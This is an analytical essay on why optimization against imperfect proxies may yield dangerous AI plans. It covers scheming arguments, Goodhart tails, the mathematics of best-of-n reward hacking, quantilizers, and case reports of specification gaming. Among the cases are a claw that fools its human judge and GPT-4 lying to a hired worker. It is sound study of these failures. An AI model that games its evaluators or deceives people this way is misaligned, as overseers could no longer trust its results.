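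Suppose the parcel company wants to deliver every parcel in the country within an hour. It asks a language model for plans, tests each one in a perfect simulator and uses the first that works. The model proposes one disastrous plan for every 10,000 harmless ones. If both kinds are equally likely to work, the company would choose a disastrous plan in about one of every 10,000 searches, no matter how many disastrous plans are possible.

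The usual reply is that hard tasks force a search beyond familiar plans. Suppose a model proposes one disastrous plan for every 10,000 harmless ones, but harmless plans work one time in a million and disastrous ones work one time in 20. Disastrous plans are then 50,000 times as likely to work, so five out of six plans that work are disastrous. A model with good tendencies can therefore still produce bad results if the task is hard enough and the company keeps only what works.

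But the model would have to propose about 167,000 plans, on average, to find one that works. A system that tried a few dozen would almost always fail, so it would be useless rather than dangerous. A system that refused every disastrous plan would need about a million tries. Turner calls the resulting drop in the chance of success the alignment tax. The world determines the size of the tax, but whether a system incurs it depends on how the system chooses plans. Turner accepts the weaker claim that optimizing hard for success might tend to produce systems that choose dangerous plans.

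Bensinger doesn't think that training on human text would solve the problem. He argues that a system can predict people without being like a person inside, just as a weather model can predict clouds without being a cloud. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay objected to its comparison with random sampling, arguing that training favours simple networks among those that perform well. For the parcel company, though, how often the model proposes a disastrous plan matters more than how closely it resembles a person inside, and researchers can measure that frequency on tasks they can test.

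### Searching for the highest grade

In 2022 Turner criticized designs in which one part of an AI proposes plans solely to get high grades from another part. He compares two schoolchildren, one who wants to work hard and another who wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard. At first both study. As the second child grows cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates time spent near the teacher too highly. Eventually he looks for a string of scribbles that would break her judgement. The first child has no reason to look for flaws in his mother's judgement.

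Choosing the plan with the highest grade favours plans that the evaluator overrates, which is called the optimizer's curse. Suppose all plans are equally good and the evaluator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three points. On average, the best-scoring of three plans is overrated by about 2.5 points, the best of 1,000 by 9.7 and the best of a million by 14.6. Some evaluators make much larger errors than a bell curve would predict, especially when a plan can include text that manipulates a human judge. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator able to withstand a planner of similar intelligence.

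An exhaustive search has to consider every plan that could fool its evaluator. People instead think of a few plans, choose one that seems good, and avoid lines of thought they expect to mislead them. Turner concludes that searching all plans for the one the evaluator grades highest creates much of the danger that alignment researchers then try to remove, and that designers should build something else.

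This is a persuasive criticism of the design, but it doesn't show that developers will avoid that design. They already generate many answers from a language model and keep the one that a learned evaluator scores highest. Turner also grants that the first child could come across a misleading plan, particularly if someone showed it to him. Real systems will therefore encounter some misleading plans, and how many depends on how they search.

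### What rewards reinforce

Training is also a search, and Turner argues that people often misdescribe what it produces. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, but it doesn't automatically make the system want reward. If a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the robot learns to recognize rubbish and pick it up. Later, the robot may work out that it could produce reward by pressing the button itself. But it has never been rewarded for doing that, so Turner sees no reason why it would start. It might even avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish.

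Textbook proofs that reinforcement learning finds the best policy assume that the learner tries everything often enough. Turner points out that if people did this, anyone would end up crossing the world for cocaine, because the drug is so rewarding. Real learners leave most options untried, and a sensible learner may avoid some on purpose.

The argument is weaker for language models. Turner originally had simpler learners in mind, but added in 2025 that a model trained on human text may already think about reward when reinforcement learning begins. If those thoughts help it score well, training can strengthen them. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a discussion on LessWrong, raises another possible exception, for algorithms that learn a model of their environment and plan with it. Turner thinks this probably depends on the share of a system's computation that goes into search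 while it is running.

### Counting possible minds

Even if an AI doesn't seek reward, training may not determine what it does seek. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* considers "schemers", systems that behave well in training only to gain power later. A schemer could earn high reward with almost any long-term goal, while an honest system needs a fairly specific one. Counted this way, there are more possible schemers than honest systems, which seems to make scheming likely.

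*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) answers with a parody. A neural network can learn to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs, so an astronomical number of functions fit the examples, and almost all of them give wrong answers elsewhere. By the same counting, the network should memorize its examples and fail on new ones, but such networks do learn to add. Training can also produce networks that fail. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced some that got nearly all their training examples right but did little better than chance on new data. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5% accuracy on new data.

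Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when nothing favours one over another. Its results depend on how the possibilities are divided up. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this with a classic puzzle about drawing a random chord across a circle. Three reasonable ways of drawing it give a chance of 1/4, 1/3 or 1/2 that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

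Carlsmith replied with the example of a man called Bob, who ate out in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Giving each restaurant equal weight would imply a 91% chance that Bob ate Chinese food. Carlsmith doesn't insist on the number, but thinks that someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes should take the possibility seriously. Learning that Bob recently played golf, in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses, would hardly change that. Similarly, a network's success at addition shows that training favors some outcomes over others, but not that it works against schemers. Unlike a network that fails on new examples, a schemer can pursue the same goal competently both in training and on new examples.

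The parody does show that counting alone is a poor guide to what training produces. Carlsmith accepts that direct evidence about which outcomes training favours would quickly outweigh the count, and adds that the report has other arguments for scheming that don't rely on counting. One is that a system may first acquire an unintended goal and only later realize that behaving well in training would protect that goal.

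Belrose and Pope also make a more direct argument about search, using an imagined hospital system. The system uses a language model to generate many operating plans, scores them with a classifier trained to predict malpractice lawsuits, and picks the plan with the lowest predicted risk. As the number of plans grows, they expect the system to choose nonsense that exploits the classifier, such as telling staff to clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital's administrator, because training on old records of safe and risky operations would not lead a classifier to score blackmail well.

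This is a serious objection to the idea that more search automatically leads to more ambitious schemes. But the chosen plan would still leave patients untreated, so it would be extreme at level 1. The result also depends on the evaluator. If the score came from events in the world, such as money arriving in an account, a successful theft would score much higher than a nonsensical plan, which would score nothing.

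### Goals that form in training

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case for disaster in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. Their version needs neither exhaustive search nor a random draw of plans:

1. Hard tasks reward systems that persist and search for ways around obstacles.
2. Many different goals lead to good behaviour in training, and training keeps whatever works soonest.
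3. A much more capable system will have options that it lacked in training, and some of these will serve its goals better than what people wanted.
4. If a superintelligence pursues such goals, human extinction will follow as a side effect.

For the first step, *The Road to Wanting* compares two drivers. One memorizes a list of turns, and the other learns the street map and can plan a route to anywhere. Training on varied tasks should favour the second, and a little planning helps even before a system is good at it. This responds to Turner's point about untried actions, because a learned planner can work out a new exploit without having been rewarded for it. Soares separates planning ability from the choice of target. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues that a system needs to pursue some targets robustly, but these needn't be the ones its developers chose.

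How much planning a task needs is uncertain. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a cure for Alzheimer's might require only good intuitions about drugs, while a cure for ageing seems to require a more determined system. As an alternative, Grace describes a house-tidying machine made of a huge number of if-then rules. It could be reliable without ever searching for strange new ways to tidy or ways to become a better planner.

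The second step relies on the ambiguity Turner found in rewards. If the only red object in a maze is the goal, an agent that likes red things and an agent that likes goals earn the same reward. Turner infers that a trained agent needn't want reward, while Yudkowsky and Soares infer that it probably won't want exactly what its trainers want. Their example in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* is a squirrel that hoards nuts without understanding winter, because the instinct evolved before a brain that could plan for spring. They think language models acquired a habit of flattering users in a similar way.

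Contraception shows how a goal can differ from what the process that produced it selected for. Evolution favoured people who had children, but it did so partly through a desire for sex, and people then invented a way to have sex without having children. They did this without searching every possible plan. In an informal poll that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, about half of 1,500 respondents refused to pay $1 to have a million children each carry one of their chromosomes. Genetically, that equals about 21,700 children. The respondents were not a representative sample, and Yudkowsky and Soares warn against taking the poll too seriously.

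The critics dispute how far the comparison with evolution goes. Developers can test a model, change its training and try again, and Belrose and Pope's evidence suggests that networks usually learn the pattern their trainers intended. Grace notes that a system that learns human faces doesn't leave out the nose, and she expects a system trained on human values to make similarly small errors. But a wrong goal, unlike an error in a face, can stay hidden until a system has new options. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith takes the worry about strange goals seriously but finds it less alarming in AIs of intermediate ability, because people don't need to give those systems long-term aims that would stay safe under extreme optimization.

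### How much optimization a goal calls for

A strange goal leads to a takeover only if a takeover is worth attempting. Grace gives the example of wanting romance. Controlling the universe would help, but it would be so hard that the idea is laughable. A takeover might be easier for an AI. Grace argues that whether it would be easy enough to be the best plan for most goals is a quantitative question, which the usual argument leaves open.

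The answer depends heavily on the goal. Suppose the parcel company's program already gets 98% of parcels delivered on time, and a failed attempt to seize the roads would get it shut down with a score of zero. Even if success guaranteed 100% on-time delivery, the attempt would raise the program's expected score only if it had more than a 98% chance of working. Now suppose the goal is instead to deliver as many parcels as possible over all time, and controlling the roads would let the program deliver a million times as many. Then a chance of just over one in a million would be enough. Grace also points out that goals with short deadlines give little reason to accumulate power. For example, a player in a timed chess game has no time to build an investment fund.

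This suggests building systems that are easily satisfied. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a lazy person who could easily create a hard-working servant might do so, and the servant might not be lazy. Large changes to the world also take less effort as a system becomes more capable. They predict that training a model to limit its effort would produce only "a surface patch", which would not last in a system able to make major scientific discoveries. Their main reason is that pushing toward a goal is a simpler and more stable way to plan than pushing by just the right amount. They offer this as a lesson from past research on the problem, but it is less firmly established than their clear prediction might suggest.

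### Where the predictions differ

Both sides can explain why chatbots seem friendly. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that if Yudkowsky and Soares were right, people would often catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, since millions of people use them every day in situations that never came up in training. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that language models learned to imitate people and that companies then trained them to seem friendly, so friendly behaviour reveals little about the models' motives. Yudkowsky and Soares's most serious predictions are also about superintelligence, and experiments on weaker systems can't test those predictions directly.

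Evidence from harder tasks and stronger searches is more informative because the two sides expect different trends there. Some of the predictions below come directly from Yudkowsky and Soares, Belrose and Pope, or Grace, and the others follow from each side's arguments.

| What researchers could observe | If hard tasks and unintended goals lead to extreme plans | If the critics are right |
|---|---|---|
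| The same system gets harder tasks | It uses forbidden methods more often as ordinary ones fail | It gives up or asks for help more often |
| A search tries more plans against a learned evaluator | More of the winning plans are schemes that would work in the world | Most of the winning plans are nonsense that fools the evaluator |
| An exploit never appeared in training | Capable planners work it out and use it | Systems rarely use it unless human text or a similar rewarded habit suggested it |
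| Developers train a system to limit its effort | The restraint weakens as the system becomes more capable | The restraint lasts about as well as other trained behaviour |
| A system gains new powers | Its behaviour moves away from what its developers intended | Its behaviour stays close to what they trained |

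## How often a limited search reaches a rare exploit

Several of these predictions depend on how often a search would find an extreme plan, which can be calculated for simple kinds of search. In the earlier example, the only plan that the parcel company's score gets wrong is a database edit that scores 100 but is worth nothing. Suppose a program proposes plans at random and proposes the edit once in a million tries, while its other plans are equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 90. These numbers are invented, and real base rates have to come from experiments.

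### Sampling and stepping stones

If each try has a probability p of producing the exploit, the chance that n tries all miss it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is one in a million, a thousand tries give a 0.1% chance and a million tries give 63%. As long as the chance is small, it is roughly n times p, so ten times as many tries make the discovery about ten times as likely. Only the total number of tries matters, so if a thousand companies each make a thousand tries, the chance that at least one of them finds the exploit is also 63%.

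Exploits that take several steps are much rarer. For example, the program might have to find the server, find a password, log in, locate the delivery records and change the times. If it takes each correct step 1% of the time, and only the last one raises the score, it will complete all five with a probability of 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. A million tries would have a 0.01% chance of finding the exploit.

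If each correct step earns a little reward, a search that keeps what works can retain the first step while it looks for the second. Each step takes about 100 tries on average, so a few hundred tries are usually enough for all five. Even one intermediate reward greatly shortens the search. If only the third and last steps earn reward, the search needs about a million tries to get through the first three steps and another 10,000 for the other two.

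A good prior can also make the exploit reachable, without any intermediate reward. If the program proposes each correct step 10% of the time instead of 1%, the full sequence comes up once in 100,000 tries. The steps may also depend on each other, since a language model that has searched for a password will probably try to use it. If the model takes the first step 1% of the time and then continues half the time at each of the other four, it completes the exploit about once in 1,600 tries. By the same multiplication, safety training that cut each step from 10% to 1% would make the exploit 100,000 times rarer.

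### Growth under reinforcement

Reinforcement learning changes the base rate as it goes. In an idealized update, the algorithm multiplies each plan's probability by e^(ηr), where r is the plan's reward and η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. After t updates, the odds of the exploit against an ordinary plan are

starting odds × e^(ηtΔ),

where Δ is the exploit's advantage in reward. Imagine that the company's model has already learned to plan good routes, so its ordinary plans all score 90 and Δ is 10. With a step size of about 0.07, each update doubles the odds of the database edit. Starting from one in a million, the edit's probability reaches 0.1% after ten updates, 51% after twenty and more than 99% after 27.

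This formula assumes that every update takes account of every plan, even those the model has never tried. Actual training learns from batches of plans that the model has tried. If a batch contains 1,000 plans, the edit has a 0.1% chance of appearing in it, so the first appearance takes about 1,000 batches on average. No update rewards the edit until then. If each batch containing the edit doubles its odds and other batches leave them unchanged, the second doubling takes about 500 more batches, the third about 250, and so on. The edit's probability per plan reaches one half after roughly 2,000 batches, but the climb from 0.1% to one half takes only about the last eleven. Someone who checks the run occasionally could easily see no sign of the edit at one check and find it in nearly every plan at the next. The five-step version, at one in ten billion, would need about ten million batches just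 to appear once. An exploit with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, whatever its reward.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard formula for the result. Each output's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is the output's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The database edit's final probability is about 2% when β is 1 and 99.8% when β is 0.5. A fairly small reduction in the penalty can therefore make a rare exploit common.

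### Choosing the best of many

When random sampling keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs from a model, researchers call it best-of-n selection. For the parcel company, the results are as follows:

| Plans drawn | Chance of choosing the edit | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 91.0 | 81.4 |
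| 1,000,000 | 63% | 96.3 | 33.1 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 100.0 | less than 0.01 |

True value peaks at about 1,000 draws. Until then, more draws mostly find better routes. After that, the routes can barely improve, and the growing chance of drawing the edit outweighs the remaining gains.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues prove that under standard assumptions, the average true value in best-of-n can change direction at most once as n grows. It may keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When it rises and then falls, they call the peak the hacking threshold. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports this rise and fall on a set of mathematics problems.

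Researchers usually measure how far selection has moved a model's outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output, they take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and then average over the outputs that the new procedure produces. For best-of-n, the calculation is short. Let u be the fraction of ordinary draws that a given output beats. In ordinary sampling, u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In best-of-n, its density is n·u^(n−1), which is the ratio of new to old probability. The average of log u under best-of-n is −1/n, so the divergence is

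log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This formula is exact when the draws never repeat or tie. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is an upper bound for a model with a finite number of outputs, and that it is nearly exact if n² times the probability of the most likely output is far below one. The bound can also be far too high. If a model has two outputs, each with probability one half, the true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, but the formula gives 5.9 for a thousand draws and keeps growing as n increases.

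The divergence grows slowly with the number of draws. Going from a thousand draws to a million raises it only from 5.9 to 12.8, although in the table that increase separates an excellent result from a terrible one. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that, in a simplified model of text, as outputs grow longer, best-of-n comes to behave like the best possible reinforcement learning with the same divergence. But reinforcement learning can reach divergences that sampling can't reach in practice, since matching a divergence of 50 would take about 10²² draws.

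The density n·u^(n−1) is never greater than n, so best-of-n can't make any output more than n times as likely as it is in a single draw. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) contains a result that implies this. The bound limits the damage from proxy errors. If ε² is the average squared error over ordinary draws, the average squared error over selected outputs is at most nε², and their average error is at most √(nε²). In the parcel example, ε² is only 0.01, because the sole error is 100 points on one plan in a million. The limit on the average error is then 3.2 points for a thousand draws. For a million draws it is 100 points, which excludes nothing because no plan has a larger error.

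In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) use a limit of this form to analyze best-of-n. Their bound on the loss has one term that shrinks as more draws turn up better outputs and another that grows as √(nε²), and they construct cases in which the loss grows that fast. They also propose an alternative that chooses outputs in proportion to how far their scores exceed a cutoff. This caps how much more likely any output can become. The cap stays the same however many outputs the company draws, so the guarantee doesn't get worse with more computing.

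### Light and heavy tails

How quickly true value falls also depends on how common very large errors are. The proxy score U is the sum of the true value V and an error X. The error has a light tail if the probability of large errors falls at least exponentially with their size, as in a bell curve, and a heavy tail if it falls more slowly than any exponential, as in the distribution of wealth.

A plan's extremely high score may come partly from its true value, V, and partly from error, X. When V and X follow independent bell curves with standard deviations of four and three points, V accounts on average for 64% (16/25) of the amount by which a score exceeds the mean. A stronger search will then find better plans, although it will also overrate them by more. When X has a heavy tail and V has a light one, an extremely high score almost always comes from a very large error, and the plan is on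 average no better than one drawn at random. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for independent V and X, under some further conditions on the tails.

They also prove that a penalty on KL divergence doesn't solve the problem when scoring errors are heavy-tailed. If an output has a tiny probability q and training raises it to α, the divergence is roughly α·log(α/q). Suppose the errors have a heavy tail, with a probability of 1/x² that an error is larger than x. A model can then raise its average score by 10 points if 1% of its outputs are overscored by about 1,000 points, at a divergence of about 0.09. It can get the same 10 points if one output in 100,000 is overscored by a million, at a divergence of about 0.00016. As the errors get larger, the penalty for the same gain shrinks toward zero. If the probability fell as e^(−x) instead, the same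 gain would require a divergence of about 10 however large the errors were.

Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies in practice on two open reward models, which are networks that score text as a stand-in for human judgement. The scores for text from a chat model looked light-tailed, and the results for random text were consistent with light tails but less clear. They also used an optimizer to search for strings with unusually high scores. A model that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.026, at a divergence of more than 13. These results are reassuring about those two models. But light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice.

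The on-time score can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, because it can't exceed 100. The database edit is still ruinous, because its error is larger than any difference between ordinary plans.

When a proxy's error depends on true value, optimizing the proxy can do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimization achieves nothing, from a strong one, under which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, don't assume that error and value are independent. They find that when both follow bell curves, true value keeps rising with further optimization as long as it varies more than the error does. They call this case benign, even though the proxy becomes almost useless for ranking the plans at the very top.

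Their example of the strong law combines a heavy-tailed error with a tendency for the largest errors to fall on the worst plans. As the score m that a plan must exceed rises, average true value falls toward its minimum in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means the error has a lighter tail. Doubling the required score cuts the average value to a quarter when b is 3, and to a sixteenth when b is 5. So in this family, lighter tails make the average value fall faster, and knowing the tail alone is not enough to predict how much value is lost.

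In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers can't know in advance which law applies, because nobody can write down the true goal. They consider the strong law a plausible default for general-purpose AI and call for a limit on optimization. But not knowing the tail's shape isn't evidence that it is heavy, and the tests by Kwa and colleagues suggest that it isn't. Maier, Maier and David's argument is stronger for rare exploits, which a sample can easily miss. Khalaf and colleagues can locate the hacking threshold by comparing proxy and true scores on a sample of outputs, and one of their datasets has 12,600 responses to each prompt. A sample of that size has only a 1.3% chance of containing an exploit that occurs in one in a million responses.

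### Limiting the search on purpose

In 2015 Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed the quantilizer, which builds a limit into how it chooses a plan. It needs a base distribution of plans that people are willing to trust, such as the plans human dispatchers would make. It ranks these plans by expected score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random from that group, weighting each plan by its probability in the base distribution (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

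Let D(a) be the probability of plan a in the base distribution. The quantilizer chooses a with probability D(a)/q if it is in the top group and zero if it isn't, apart from a small adjustment at the boundary. Either way, the probability is at most D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the cost of a plan that the score leaves out, and assume it is never negative. The expected cost is the sum of each plan's cost times its probability, so

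expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.

A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of plans can cause at most 100 times as much harm, on average, as one that picks from the whole base distribution. For the parcel company, it would choose the database edit once in 10,000 runs. Best-of-100 has the same risk, but its plans have an average true value of 89.1, compared with about 89.5 for the quantilizer. Taylor proved that no method with the same guarantee on harm achieves a higher expected score. The company can also draw as many plans as it likes to estimate which ones belong in the top 1%, without becoming any more likely to choose the edit.

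The bound is only useful if the base distribution is very safe and q isn't too small. Hard tasks make both conditions harder to meet. In the earlier example of one-hour delivery, about one plan in 10,000 was disastrous, and only about six in a million worked. A quantilizer that kept just the plans that work would have a bound of 17 on its probability of disaster, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

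The assumption that hidden costs are never negative also matters. Suppose half the dispatchers' plans have a hidden benefit worth 50 points and the other half have a hidden harm of the same size. The average hidden cost is zero, but the top half by score might consist entirely of harmful plans. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a useful guarantee needs a limit on how far the score can underestimate a plan. Without that limit, imitating people gives a better guarantee than quantilizing.

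Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games, using human demonstrations as the base distribution. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned its proxy score by leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. Reinforcement learners gamed the proxy in all three tasks and got lower true scores than the quantilizers. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, and did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee.

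Repeated decisions weaken the bound quickly. If a system quantilizes each step separately, every step can multiply a plan's probability by 1/q. With q at 10%, the probability of the five-step database edit could rise from one in ten billion to one in 100,000. Quantilizing over complete plans avoids this, since a plan can become at most ten times more likely, but it limits the system to something close to the best plans that people would already make. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) finds a related problem for agents that move around an environment. The paper's guarantee can become much weaker when an agent has to spend much of its time travelling between rewarding states.

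Finally, a quantilizer needs a base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted one would come from. It also warns that designers can keep accepting more risk for better performance until the system suddenly fails, and notes that a quantilizer has no particular reason to build other quantilizers. In practice, the base would probably be a network trained to imitate people, and such a network gives every action at least some probability. If dispatchers would edit the database once in a trillion plans but their imitator gives that edit a one-in-a-million chance, the guarantee is based on the imitator's probability.

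*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) makes this criticism of KL penalties that use a learned imitator. It proposes a pessimistic imitator that gives low probability to anything the person it imitates might never do, and that asks for help when unsure. But sometimes no available policy will stay close to such a cautious imitator, so the system may keep needing a person to step in.

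## Case reports from artificial evolution and reinforcement learning

The one-in-a-million database edit is invented, but researchers have seen limited searches find real exploits since at least the 1990s. For years they mostly shared these stories at conferences, but two groups have since collected them from the people who ran the experiments.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, asked mailing lists of artificial evolution researchers for cases that had surprised them. They chose 32 accounts from 90 submissions, covering the work of more than 50 people, for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a chosen account became a co-author, so the experimenters put their names to the descriptions. Lehman and colleagues published the final version in *Artificial Life* in 2020.

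The sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), covers other kinds of machine learning. It presents 26 accounts from more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new, and the other ten come from papers, interviews and posts. The organizers asked for stories on social media and wrote directly to people they thought had one. They quote the experimenters and list where each account came from, and they followed up with some of the researchers for details.

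This checking can make a famous story less dramatic. In 2023 the press reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps bots out of websites. The model told the worker that it had a vision impairment. Dharna and colleagues point out that researchers had suggested hiring someone, supplied the account and operated the browser, although the model came up with the lie itself.

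### Exploits with stepping stones

Researchers at OpenAI trained a reinforcement learning agent to maximize its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, assuming that a high score meant racing well. But as OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* explains, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets reappear after a boat knocks them over, and it learned to circle there, timing its turns to hit them as they came back. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

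The boat's circling is level 1, unintended play within the rules, and each step toward it earns points immediately. A boat that drifts into the lagoon and hits one target earns points. It earns more by turning to hit a second, and more still by coming back when the first has reappeared. The track's layout mattered as much as the scoring. Dharna and colleagues doubt that the agent would have learned to go in circles if the track had had no lagoon.

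Designers often add such stepping stones themselves, because a reward given only for final success is too rare to learn from. Booth, Knox and colleagues note that experts typically design the more frequent rewards by trial and error. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) uses the CoastRunners boat to show that rewards along the way can change which policy is best.

An earlier paper, *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* by Bird and Layzell, describes an evolutionary search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steadily repeating signal. They wanted 25,000 cycles per second from ten transistors, without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. The search built each candidate on a physical circuit board, measured its output and bred from the best. A computer could reset the board's switches in under a thousandth of a second.

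In early trials, Layzell rewarded only the frequency and strength of oscillation. This didn't work, because a network of transistors is extremely unlikely to oscillate by chance. So Layzell also rewarded the strength of any output, even noise. If a is the strength of the output, f its average frequency, and f_min and f_max the lowest and highest frequencies measured, the score was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

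for frequencies above 60 cycles per second, and just a for anything lower. The constant k sets the weight of the second term, which is largest when the signal is steady and on target.

The reward for noise worked as intended in 10 of 20 runs, which produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio waves from nearby computers, with the circuit board's metal tracks acting as an aerial. The frequency of these signals jumped around, but the scoring program sampled only two thousandths of a second, and over that time they were steady enough to score well.

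Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) quotes Bird as saying that "one sudden key mutation" probably let the circuit pick up radio. The reward for noise had already favoured amplifiers. If he is right, an amplifier needed only one more change to become a receiver, so the exploit was within reach of a search that moves in small steps.

The radio is level 2, since it used a feature of the environment that the designers had overlooked. It used signals from outside the task, but it didn't get past a barrier or break a rule to do so. The designers had guarded against one stray signal, the 50-cycle hum of mains electricity, by choosing the 60-cycle cutoff so that the hum wouldn't count as oscillation. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation couldn't have produced the radio, because a simulated circuit can respond only to things that its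 programmer included. On the physical board, the search could use anything that affected the measurements. In earlier experiments, some circuits stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope measuring them, because it had become part of the circuit.

Opponents can also create stepping stones for each other. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes, ramps and walls, rewarding one team for staying hidden and the other for finding it. At first the world had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever, which is level 1. After the researchers enclosed the playing area, the hiders learned to barricade themselves in, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the barricades. Eventually the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, which was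 possible only because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the ground. The hiders also found that, because of a bug, a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle would pass through the wall and out of the game.

Both tricks are level 2. An agent moving at random would rarely climb a ramp, step onto a box and ride it in a useful direction. But seekers that could already use ramps needed only a few more moves to do this, and ordinary searching no longer brought much reward once the hiders had a good defence.

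Paul Christiano and colleagues (2017) tried to train a robot claw to grasp an object using a human judge instead of a written reward function. A person repeatedly watched two short clips and chose the one that looked closer to success, and the system learned a reward from these choices. Because the person saw the scene from only one viewpoint, the robot learned to put its claw between the camera and the object so that the claw seemed to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

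From one camera, the claw looks right if it lines up with the object horizontally and vertically. A real grasp also requires the right distance and control of the fingers. A search that gradually improves how the clip looks will therefore tend to find the fake grasp before the real one. This is a mild case of level 3, since the robot raised its score by giving its evaluator a false impression, though calling it sabotage would be misleading. The robot didn't need to know that anyone was watching, because the person mistakenly rewarded whatever positions happened to look convincing.

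### Exploits that were easy to find

Some exploits need no stepping stones because a search is likely to try them early. Jakob Foerster gave Dharna and colleagues an example from the strategy game StarCraft II, in which researchers were training teams of agents to win small battles, without intermediate rewards. The agents' rewards rose because they ran out of the area in which the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in player, which was fairly good at fighting, took over. The researchers thought the agents were learning to fight until they watched the games.

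Running off the edge takes no skill, so a barely trained team would probably do it now and then, and it would win more often when it did. The exploit is level 2, and the researchers removed it by changing what happened at the boundary. When they added intermediate rewards for damaging the enemy, agents facing units with regrowing shields learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again. That exploit is level 1 and, like the boat's, earns reward at every step.

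Robert Feldt had a similar surprise in 1997 with an evolutionary search for software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Feldt expected it to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They applied a force too large for the simulator to store, so the number sometimes came out as zero and the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

The way a program represents its plans can make strange plans more likely. In a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, students' programs played a version of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by immediately choosing an extremely distant square. Its opponents expanded their boards to include the square, ran out of memory and crashed. The player could find this trick because its designers had let it output a huge range of coordinates.

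David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2018) trained neural networks to imitate the video game *Doom*, in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. They then used an evolutionary method to train a tiny controller inside the imitation. In some runs, the controller moved in a way that stopped the monsters from ever shooting. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving in a certain way. The controller scored well in the imitation, but this kind of policy fails in the real game.

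The imitation was reliable only in situations like those it had learned from, so the controller could gain by steering it into unfamiliar ones. The controller also had access to the imitation's internal state, which a normal player never sees, and this made the errors easier to exploit. A movement that suppressed even one fireball would probably have raised the score a little, so this search may have had stepping stones as well. I count it as level 2 because the flaw was in the simulated world, although the same flawed network also determined how well the controller seemed to be doing.

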